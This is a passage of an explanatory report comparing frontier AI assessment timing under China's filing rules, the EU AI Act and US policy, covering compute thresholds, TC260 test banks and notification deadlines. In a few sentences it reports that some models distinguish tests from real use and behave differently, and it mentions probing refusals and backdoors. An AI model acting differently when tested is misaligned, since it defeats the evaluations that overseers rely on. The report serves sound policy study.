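# When frontier AI models must be assessed: approval before launch, notification during development, or publication at release

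## What do "before launch" and "at release" mean for a frontier model?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and since 2023 governments in China, the European Union and the United States have made rules about that testing. The rules differ widely in timing. China's apply before the public can use a service, while the European Union's can apply when a training run is still being planned. Comparing them requires some knowledge of how models are developed, because a developer can test different things at different stages and people often use a model well before its launch.

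A *foundation model* is an AI model trained on large and varied data so that it can serve many purposes. *Frontier models* are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples as of March 2025. Newer models have since overtaken both, so a law needs a definition that changes more slowly.

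Most legislators have drawn that line by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to make the model. California's statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models above 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The top tier of the EU's AI Act starts at a tenth of that, 10^25. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates from May 2026 put three models above California's threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

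An *assessment* is the testing and analysis by which a developer or a state judges what harm a model could do. Under most company policies, the developer first lists the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how the assessment then establishes whether the model has any of these capabilities and informs decisions about what to do next.

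To test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, testers might give it the code of a program with a known flaw and the tools to run it, then see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. They can move on to harder targets and test whether the model would let an amateur do what used to take a skilled team. Other tests check whether the safeguards make the model refuse such a request from a stranger, and how much effort it takes to get around the refusal. The ability to find flaws already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which, according to CSIS, could find thousands of flaws across major operating systems on its own.

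A low score on such a test is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out. For this reason, the company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, include a commitment to avoid underestimating the model. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The result also depends on which version of the model the testers had and what they could do with it.

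### The stages of a model's life

Before a training run begins, there is no model to test or misuse, but the developer can still make a forecast. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company picks comparable existing models as a reference class and sets out the capabilities it expects and the kind of deployment it plans. The developer also knows in advance how large the run will be. *Recital 112* of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing resources up front. At this stage, the developer can easily shrink the run or remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

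The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main parts of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad abilities but little polish. Post-training refines the base model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing.

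Testers can therefore start before the model is finished, on saved snapshots of it. The blogger miclchen collected companies' disclosures about this in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Outside testers had snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, before OpenAI launched it on 13 May. These snapshots were at different stages of training, and their safeguards varied in maturity. A snapshot may differ in important ways from the released model. This difference matters more than it once did because a growing share of capability gains comes from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a test of the base model can miss much of what the finished model will do.

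Few people have access to a model in training, but its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, already exist as files that a thief could copy. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that stopping the training run does not remove this danger.

The next stage is *internal use*, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that this stage commonly lasts weeks or months. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may test the model during this period, but they may also write software with it or use it to help build its successor.

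A model in internal use can be rather different from the product that customers later see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and systems that can read a company's private code or start new training runs. At this stage the developer can test a nearly finished model with real tools and observe it in real work. By contrast, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that third-party evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks also depend on how the developer uses and governs the model in-house.

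A model can endanger the public even while it is only used internally. It can be stolen, an employee can misuse it, or an AI agent (a model with tools that carries out tasks by itself) can pursue a goal its developer never intended. METR lists all of these as dangers to the public that a test just before launch comes too late to prevent. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may also keep a model for its own use and never offer it to anyone else.

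In a *limited release*, the developer gives access to selected customers or partners. By this stage there is a whole system to test, including the model and any filters, web access and other software in the product. The safeguards are exposed to outside users, but the group is small, and the developer knows who is in it and can cut off anyone who abuses the access. A failure may affect the partners' own systems and customers.

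*Public launch* opens the model to everyone, including people who mean harm. Users then try far more things than any test team could, and researchers, journalists and competitors examine the results. The developer can still withdraw a model that users reach through its servers, but if it has published the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

After launch, developers continue to fine-tune the model, connect it to new sources of data and fix problems that users report, so the model on offer six months later may differ from the one the testers examined. Internal use also continues. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) applies the term "internal use" to released models too, where the developer runs them in-house with fewer safety filters or wider access. The stages overlap, and a developer may be post-training one version of a model while its staff use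 another.

### What "timing" includes

When people say that a law requires assessment "before release", they may mean several things. It helps to separate the event that triggers the duty, the deadlines for doing the assessment and for showing somebody the result, and whether the release has to wait for an answer.

The trigger can be a fact about the model, such as the compute used to build it, or something the developer does, such as giving outsiders access. It determines how early the law applies to a model. Even a dangerous model falls outside a law triggered by public availability if it has no users, but a law triggered by compute can cover it.

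The deadlines for assessing a model and for disclosing the results often fall close together, but they serve different purposes. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the results, before or at the same time as they deploy a new model. The developer must therefore have results by that day, but the statute does not set how much earlier testing should end, so a developer can meet the publication deadline even if it finished testing the night before. How much a reader sees also depends on who receives the results. A regulator can read a confidential document in full, whereas a published one may leave out trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

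Developers tend to worry most about waiting. Two laws can both require assessment "before release" but affect a company's planning very differently. If a law only requires a document by launch day, the developer chooses the date and can send out the document and the model at the same time. If the launch depends on an official answer, the official controls the timing.

### Four kinds of rule

An *approval rule* makes a public launch unlawful until an authority has accepted the assessment or filing. Medicines regulation is the familiar example, and *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that such a regime, which it calls "approval regulation", deserves serious consideration for frontier AI. China comes closest to having one. According to TMTPost (2023), its generative AI rules, which cover services to the public in mainland China, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before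 launch.

A *review window* is a fixed period before release in which a government may test a model, with or without the power to block the release. The US federal scheme is voluntary and doesn't include that power. Under the White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

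Under a *publication rule*, the developer can launch when it chooses, as long as it publishes a report by then. California has such a rule, and New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws.

The European Union imposes a *continuing duty*, which requires the developer to assess the model throughout its life instead of once. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will, but does not make the launch depend on a reply. Companies that sign the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also commit to lighter tests at chosen points in development and, at a minimum, a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

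Actual laws mix these types. The European code attaches a fixed deadline to its continuing duty, and California adds periodic reports on internal use to its publication rule. The types differ in who decides the launch date. Only an approval rule takes that decision away from the developer altogether, though a review window could do so temporarily if the government had the power to enforce it.

### What counts as deployment

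The word "deployment" can be confusing because its definition varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for making a system available for its intended use, whether inside or outside the company. Meta distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release. California law defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A model can therefore be deployed under California law long before its public launch, but internal use alone does not count. The AI Act uses the term *placing on the market* for first making a model available in the EU in the course of business.

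A hypothetical timeline shows how much the definition matters. Suppose a company with customers in all these places decides in January to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its staff start using the model in June, a few partner firms get access on 1 August, and the public gets access in October.

The EU notice is due in January, before training begins. If the company takes part in the federal scheme and the government decides that the model qualifies, officials could have access from early July, a month before the partners and about three months before the public. The Californian report is due by 1 August if the partners are using the model in their own businesses, but not until October if they are mainly evaluating it. The company must complete the Chinese assessment and filing before the service opens to the public in mainland China, regardless of how the partners used the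 model in August.

If the company instead cancels the launch and the partner programme and keeps the model for its own researchers, the Californian launch report and the Chinese filing never fall due. The EU position is less clear. Kwon and Casper find that the AI Act could cover internal use in several ways, some of which have unclear boundaries.

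## What must a developer do before a public launch in China?

A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China normally has to test it, send the results to the cyberspace authorities and wait until they list the service. The main legal text sets no deadline before launch, and most of the procedure comes from older rules, a technical standard and the regulator's practice.

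### The Interim Measures and the rules behind them

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version on 10 July with six other central government bodies, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules took effect on 15 August. Article 2 of the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The rules do not cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface (API) as a service, so a company can be a provider without its own chatbot.

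Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, and the authorities apply it beyond services that could shape what people think or help them organise. Mercedes-Benz, for example, went through filing for its in-car virtual assistant, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The requirement does not depend on training compute, so even a small model on a phone can need the whole procedure.

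Article 17 leaves the details of the security assessment to "relevant state provisions", which most naturally means a set of 2018 rules for internet services with the same two properties. Under those rules, the provider assesses a new service or function itself or through an outside agency, and submits the report to the local cyberspace office and the police before the service or function goes live. These rules are the clearest textual basis for an assessment before launch.

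The algorithm rules have a different timetable, under which a company can lawfully file after it already has users. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI law for the law firm Han Kun, traces the filing duty to provisions on recommendation algorithms from 2022 and on "deep synthesis" from 2023. Deep synthesis covers software that generates text, speech, images or virtual people, and companies that supply this technology to others must also file. The 2022 provisions give the provider ten working days after the service begins to submit basic information about the algorithm and a self-assessment.

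Before launch, a developer normally has to file its generative AI service with the CAC under the Interim Measures. This procedure is more demanding than the one in Article 17, which on its own would let a developer submit its assessment report, open the service and file the algorithm a week later. Apps built on a model already filed under the Interim Measures go through a lighter procedure, called registration. 朱 and 吕 (2026), two lawyers at the firm JT&N, report in *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?") that companies often confuse these procedures, and that many assume their model supplier's filing covers their own product.

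| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The algorithm behind a service | Cyberspace authorities, through an online system | Within ten working days after the service begins |
| Generative AI filing | A service and its model, with a safety assessment report | The local cyberspace office, then the CAC and other national bodies | Before public launch, in practice |
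| Registration | An app or function that directly calls a filed model | The local cyberspace office | Before public launch, in practice |

The choice between filing and registration depends on how much of the model the company controls. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents does not usually change the model's status. A company must file if it trains its own model or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers for the public. According to 朱 and 吕, no public rule sets how much fine-tuning turns an app into a new model service, so a company has to consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially and who controls the result.

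Newer legislation has added to this system without replacing it. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding a clause on AI safety and development that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025) by the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). The penalties in Article 21 of the Interim Measures come partly from that law. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued separate measures, effective in July, on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. Providers must define security requirements for deployment, operation, upgrades and the end of the service, according to GMT8 Press' *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (2026). A general AI law is still in preparation, and Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists a statement from the national planning agency about speeding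 it up.

### What the company has to test

The tests come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003) and asked companies to assess themselves against it when they file and to submit the report. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but the drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it, alongside state institutes and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

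Both documents list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, pornography, and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The remaining two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical or financial information.

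The company first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it should update every month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups, and at least 20 for each of the others. Human reviewers then put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company repeats the test with automated tools such as keyword lists and classifiers, with the same pass rate. A model can therefore give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, although ordinary users would see a lower rate because the test questions are about risky subjects.

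Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 questions from the first bank, which it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 from the second, which it should answer. The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass simply by making its model refuse all political questions, which would be the easiest way to do well on the other tests.

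Some checks apply to training data, long before there is a service to launch. If more than 5% of a sample from a data source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use that source. TC260 also asked for a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set, with 96% of them acceptable. The 2025 standard adds rules for models that run on a phone or another device, and regular inspections for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input.

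The 2024 document let the company do the assessment itself or hire an agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the legal representative and of the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part. A company could report that it had failed a requirement if it explained why and described what it would do about it. The report could then conclude that the company met the requirements "partially", and the authorities would decide how to respond.

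### Unlawful content and dangerous capabilities

Most of what a developer must do before launch is content moderation. The tests measure how a chatbot answers questions but don't measure what a determined user could get it to do with tools.

In the general provisions of its 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the danger that people would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no question bank or pass rate to this advice, and neither the requirements nor the risk list of the 2025 standard has an equivalent passage.

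The two kinds of test overlap a little. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as content that endangers national security or breaks the law, so a model that gave them out would score worse. But the model only has to refuse, and the company does not have to find out whether it can produce the instructions or how hard they would be for a user to extract. A model capable of breaking into a hospital's computers might well pass if it refused the sampled questions and gave acceptable answers about Chinese history.

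A developer can voluntarily test for dangerous capabilities, and the authorities may ask about them during their review, but the published pass rates do not depend on these tests. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), a commentary on American policy, compares Chinese filing with the US government's tests of unreleased models. Both governments want to see models earlier because enforcement after release may come too late, but Carvao also points out that the Chinese system is closely tied to information control. China's rules are therefore a more useful precedent for the timing of frontier safety assessments than for their content.

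### Is a filing an approval?

On paper, the *bei'an* filing looks like a notification. The word ordinarily means putting something on record, which is less than asking for permission. The Interim Measures distinguish the two, since Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative permit under other laws. They also contain no grounds for refusing a filing, no time limit for the authorities and no procedure for appeal.

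Officials describe the filing as an approval. In the Mercedes-Benz case, the city of Beijing first recommended the model for filing, and it then passed a review by several national authorities, including the CAC's party counterpart. The city government called the product "approved for operation". The case also shows that the local office screens the application and passes it up, and the national bodies make the final decision.

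Even Apple, with all its resources, completed its filing before launching Apple Intelligence in China. On 15 July 2026, the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence and six other AI services on phones had completed filing, in a notice reposted by 网信北京 as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China* (Sellers, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that this cleared the way for a long-expected launch. By October, the state newspaper China Daily ran the headline *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026).

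A provider must display its model's name and filing number in the app or on the product page, and it gets a number only once the filing process is completed. A company that hears nothing from the authorities therefore has no number to display. The 2022 algorithm provisions give the authorities 30 working days to list a complete submission, but the Interim Measures have no equivalent deadline and do not treat silence as consent. Outright refusals are harder to study because the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies it turned down or how many withdrew.

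Nothing physically prevents a company from launching without filing. 朱 and 吕 describe one that added AI answers to its product through the API of a filed model and assumed that it needed no procedure of its own. Local inspectors disagreed, and the company had to correct this. In April 2026 the CAC made unfiled and unregistered services a priority of a national enforcement campaign, whose first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products. That total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many had not filed.

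Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 has authorities start with warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can also have other agencies block access to services from abroad. An established company with a well-known product is unlikely to risk these penalties, so the filing requirement works as an approval rule for it. For a small app among thousands, the requirement may work more like a duty that authorities enforce later, if at all.

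### When the model changes

Developers update their models far more often than they launch new products, so it matters whether each version needs a new filing. Article 17 mentions changes to an algorithm filing, and the 2025 standard requires the company to organise a new in-house safety assessment after "important" updates and keep the records. The standard does not define "important" or require the company to hold back the update until an official has read the assessment.

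The regulator's figures suggest that few model updates lead to a formal change to a filing. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026), records 133 new filings in September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing filing. The list already had more than 1,100 services at the end of August, and their providers surely changed more than one model in two months. Some new versions may have gone through as new filings, but companies probably handled most of them in-house.

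A developer may have to return to the authorities when it changes where its service runs. Apple's July filing was for phones. In November the company completed another step to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed by the business news outlet Yicai beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A developer that puts a much stronger model behind the same chatbot may therefore face fewer formalities than one that moves the same model to a new device, which is odd if the purpose is to catch new capabilities.

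### How long filing takes, and how many services have completed it

The best recent figure for filing time comes from Beijing. At a press conference in February 2026, city officials reported that they had cut the average from four months to two by giving each company individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Beijing had completed 216 filings by then, more than any other place in the country, and filing may take longer in a province whose officials have handled only a few. The average is also a poor guide to an individual developer's case, since it presumably leaves out applicants that gave up or were still waiting. It is also unclear whether the two months include the time a company spends preparing its test report.

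By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions. The list includes car assistants, phone features and many specialised services, and one company can have several entries, so fewer than 1,245 of the filings are for frontier models.

The number of completed filings stood at 748 at the end of 2025, including 446 added that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It grew by about 30 a month to reach 868 by the end of April 2026, and then by about 63 a month until October. The enforcement campaign that began in April may have pushed companies that were already online to file, but faster processing and a larger number of products could also explain the increase. The authorities now complete roughly two filings a day, which leaves limited time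 to examine each in depth.

### Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023

Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, was introduced before China had specific rules for generative AI and later came under the present system. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Individuals could use it with an invitation code, and companies could apply for access to the model through Baidu's cloud business. The CAC did not publish its draft regulation on generative AI until April, but the deep synthesis provisions had been in force since January, so Baidu already had some rules to follow.

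During the restricted trial, which lasted five and a half months, Baidu collected feedback from users and moved the chatbot to a newer model, Ernie 3.5, while the government finished its rules. The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August, and Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August. Several other Chinese developers, including Baichuan, Zhipu and SenseTime, opened their chatbots on the same day. Competitors rarely finish their products on the same date, so the authorities probably approved these chatbots together as a first batch.

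The filing procedure did not exist for most of the five and a half months, so that period does not show how long filing takes. The public opening came only 16 days after the new rules took effect, and Baidu and the regulator must have done much of the work beforehand.

The trial also shows how a limited release can fit into a system built around public launches. Invited users could try Ernie Bot for months while the general public could not. The Interim Measures do not define "the public" or set the number of testers at which a trial becomes a public service. A small test with named partners probably would not count as a public launch, but a company that gave invitation codes to a million people today would struggle to argue that it had not yet launched.

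### Open weights

The Chinese rules don't clearly cover published weights. They apply to a *service* that provides generated content to the public, and a file of weights generates nothing until somebody runs it. On this reading, a developer can upload the weights before filing, and the duty to file begins when the developer or another company offers the running model to the mainland public. A regulator might try to apply the rules to downloads as well, because Article 22 includes services provided through APIs "and other means". No provision in the Interim Measures specifies whether filing must come before publication.

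On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download and also offered the model through its own chatbot and API. The chatbot and the API are clearly services, so offering them to mainland users requires a filing. A foreign company that downloaded the weights that day and ran them for customers abroad had no Chinese procedure to follow. It is unclear under the rules whether switching the existing chatbot to R1 required a new filing, a change to an old one or only an internal reassessment.

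Whether such a model has been filed matters to Chinese companies that want to build on it. Under the 2024 document, providers that use another company's foundation model should choose one that has been filed. 朱 and 吕 are more flexible. They think a company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public should treat this as a service that it has to file itself. Either way, someone has to file before the service can lawfully be offered to the mainland public. A developer that hopes for Chinese business customers therefore has a commercial reason to file early, even if uploading the model doesn't itself require a filing.

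Suspending an unfiled service does not affect copies of its weights that people have already downloaded. Filing earlier would not help much either, because the tests mostly measure things other than dangerous capabilities.

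## When must a developer notify and assess in the European Union?

China's procedure begins once a company has a service to offer. In the European Union, the duty to notify can begin before training starts. The duty to assess lasts until the model goes out of use, but the company never has to wait for permission.

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act contain the main duties, and two documents from July 2025 add detail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice applies only to companies that sign it, and its Safety and Security chapter sets most of the deadlines.

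### The 10^25 presumption

A *systemic-risk model* has "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so under Article 51 any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations of compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but developers can estimate compute fairly easily.

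The cumulative count of computation includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating training data that the developer keeps private, even if it discards most of that data. The count excludes evaluations and attempts to break the safeguards, so thorough testing can't push a model over the threshold.

The count also leaves out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A small model distilled from a frontier model could therefore be very capable and still stay below 10^25. The Commission can designate such a model as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The duties then start when the Commission informs the developer.

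### How a developer can know before training ends

Suppose a company plans a language model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the European Commission gives a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and four more when the training software works out how to adjust the model. In this case:

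C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25

The company has to choose the size of the model and collect the data before it starts, so it knows both numbers in advance.

The company can check the result against its hardware. The Commission's second formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve on average. Suppose the company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and they average half that speed. They perform about 4.3 × 10^23 operations a day. At that rate, the run will take about 42 days, and the model will cross the threshold on day 24.

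Estimates made this early are rough, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Even 30% less than 1.8 × 10^25 is well above the threshold, but a run planned at 9 × 10^24 could end on either side. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, including any later fine-tuning. If a model finishes pre-training at 8 × 10^24 and the company then decides to use another 3 × 10^24 on post-training, that decision takes the model over the threshold.

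### When the two weeks start

Article 52 requires notice "without delay" and within two weeks at most. For a planned run, the two weeks usually start when the developer learns that the model will meet the threshold, well before the model meets it. If the company in the example settles its plan on 1 March and starts training on 1 April, it has to notify by 15 March. If it waited until the model crossed the threshold on 24 April and then took two weeks, it would notify on 8 May, nearly eight weeks late and a few days before the end of the run.

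A plan may not become certain on any particular day, as the company reserves chips, changes the model's size and perhaps delays the project. The Commission therefore expects notice once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold, and it wants developers to make their estimate before the main pre-training run. Developers still have some control over the date, because a company that finished its estimate just before the run could notify almost two weeks into training and remain within the two-week maximum, though it might have to explain why it had not known earlier.

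The Commission takes the view that the duties can begin before launch. Article 52 supports this reading because it expressly covers models that have not yet met the threshold, which would make little sense if the duties began only at launch. A company could still argue that an unfinished model creates no duties, because the Act's definitions exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and define a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. Only the Court of Justice could settle the question.

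A company that modifies someone else's model may have to notify too. In the Commission's view, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one also counts as one. Few companies currently modify models on that scale.

### What the notice contains and how to contest the classification

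The notice can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimated compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer calculated it. The developer does not have to include test results, which often would not exist yet, so the Commission learns that a large model is coming but very little about how dangerous it might be.

Sending it is not a request for permission, so the developer can start or continue training without a reply.

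A developer that thinks its model does not belong in the top tier can send its arguments with the notice. It has to show that the model won't match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results or forecasts based on smaller models. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. A developer whose model is just above 10^25 has a better case than it would have had in 2023, because the standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards will make a highly capable model safe, since it expects the developer to assess and maintain those safeguards under the systemic-risk rules.

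The duties still apply while the Commission considers a developer's arguments against the classification. If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it must first send the developer a draft decision and hear the developer's response. If it accepts them, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines give the Commission a deadline, so a developer can't count on a favorable decision before launch.

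A developer that fails to notify when required risks a fine. The Commission can then designate the model without a notification, and the duties apply retroactively from when the model met the legal condition. A developer whose model the Commission designated for other reasons, such as the model's reach, can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence.

### What the Act requires of everyone

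Article 55 requires every developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

Article 55 does not say when developers must carry out these duties. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, concludes that developers must evaluate a model before they first place it on the market. This timing comes from recital 114, which explains the law but does not create duties by itself. Even so, a company that tested a model only after launch would struggle to show that it had complied with Article 55.

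The Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the main pre-training run and which includes everything the developer later does to the model. The developer must assess risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. Notice can be due before the run starts, so it may come before there is anything to assess.

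### What signatories of the Code add

The European Commission's Code of Practice turns these general duties into a schedule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's Safety and Security chapter went far beyond existing industry practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the Code.

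| Step | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Commission | Every developer | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will |
| Safety framework | Signatories | Four weeks after the notice, and at least two weeks before placing on the market |
| Lighter assessments | Signatories | At points in development that the company chooses |
| Full assessment | Signatories, under the Code's method | Before placing on the market, and again before major changes |
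| Model Report to the AI Office | Signatories | By placing on the market, or up to 15 business days later under conditions |
| Updated Model Report | Signatories | When the safety case weakens, and at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Report of a serious incident | Every developer | Without undue delay; for signatories, between two and 15 days |

If Meta trains a model above the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out the four tasks in Article 55, but it has not promised a Model Report or six-monthly updates. It must also show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods are adequate. The Commission suggests comparing those methods with the Code point by point, and warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

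Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act, but does not prove that it does. The Commission may also reduce a fine for a company that kept its commitments. Because the Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, a signatory that breaks it would probably soon face an investigation.

### From the safety framework to the full assessment

A signatory first needs a safety framework, which divides each type of risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier. The framework must also state when the company expects to build a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. If the company in the example notified on 15 March, it would have to finish its framework by 12 April, less than two weeks into training. It would then have five business days to give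 the AI Office an unredacted copy. Once the model is on the market, the company must review the framework at least every 12 months.

During development, signatories carry out lighter assessments, which can be automated tests. Each company chooses the trigger points and justifies them in its framework. For instance, it might test the model each time training compute doubles, or before it gives access to more staff or lets the model use new tools. If a result is worrying, the company has to test more widely or start a full assessment early. The Code sets no minimum number of these tests, so how much they reveal depends heavily on the trigger points.

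Before placing the model on the market, the company has to complete a full assessment. It identifies the risks the model could create, always including those listed in the Code's appendix, and develops scenarios for how each could cause harm. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or users find a way around the safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. It can reuse earlier results that are still valid.

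Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest the European system comes to a barrier before launch, but the company sets the criteria and makes the decision. It does not need the AI Office's approval first, though the Office can challenge the decision later.

The full assessment is due by the time a model is placed on the EU market, which can happen well before the public launch and does not require a sale. The European Commission's examples include providing access through an API and copying the model to a single customer's computers. Some internal use also counts. A limited release to one European partner could therefore trigger the deadline, but a launch only outside the EU would not.

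### The Model Report and how late it can be

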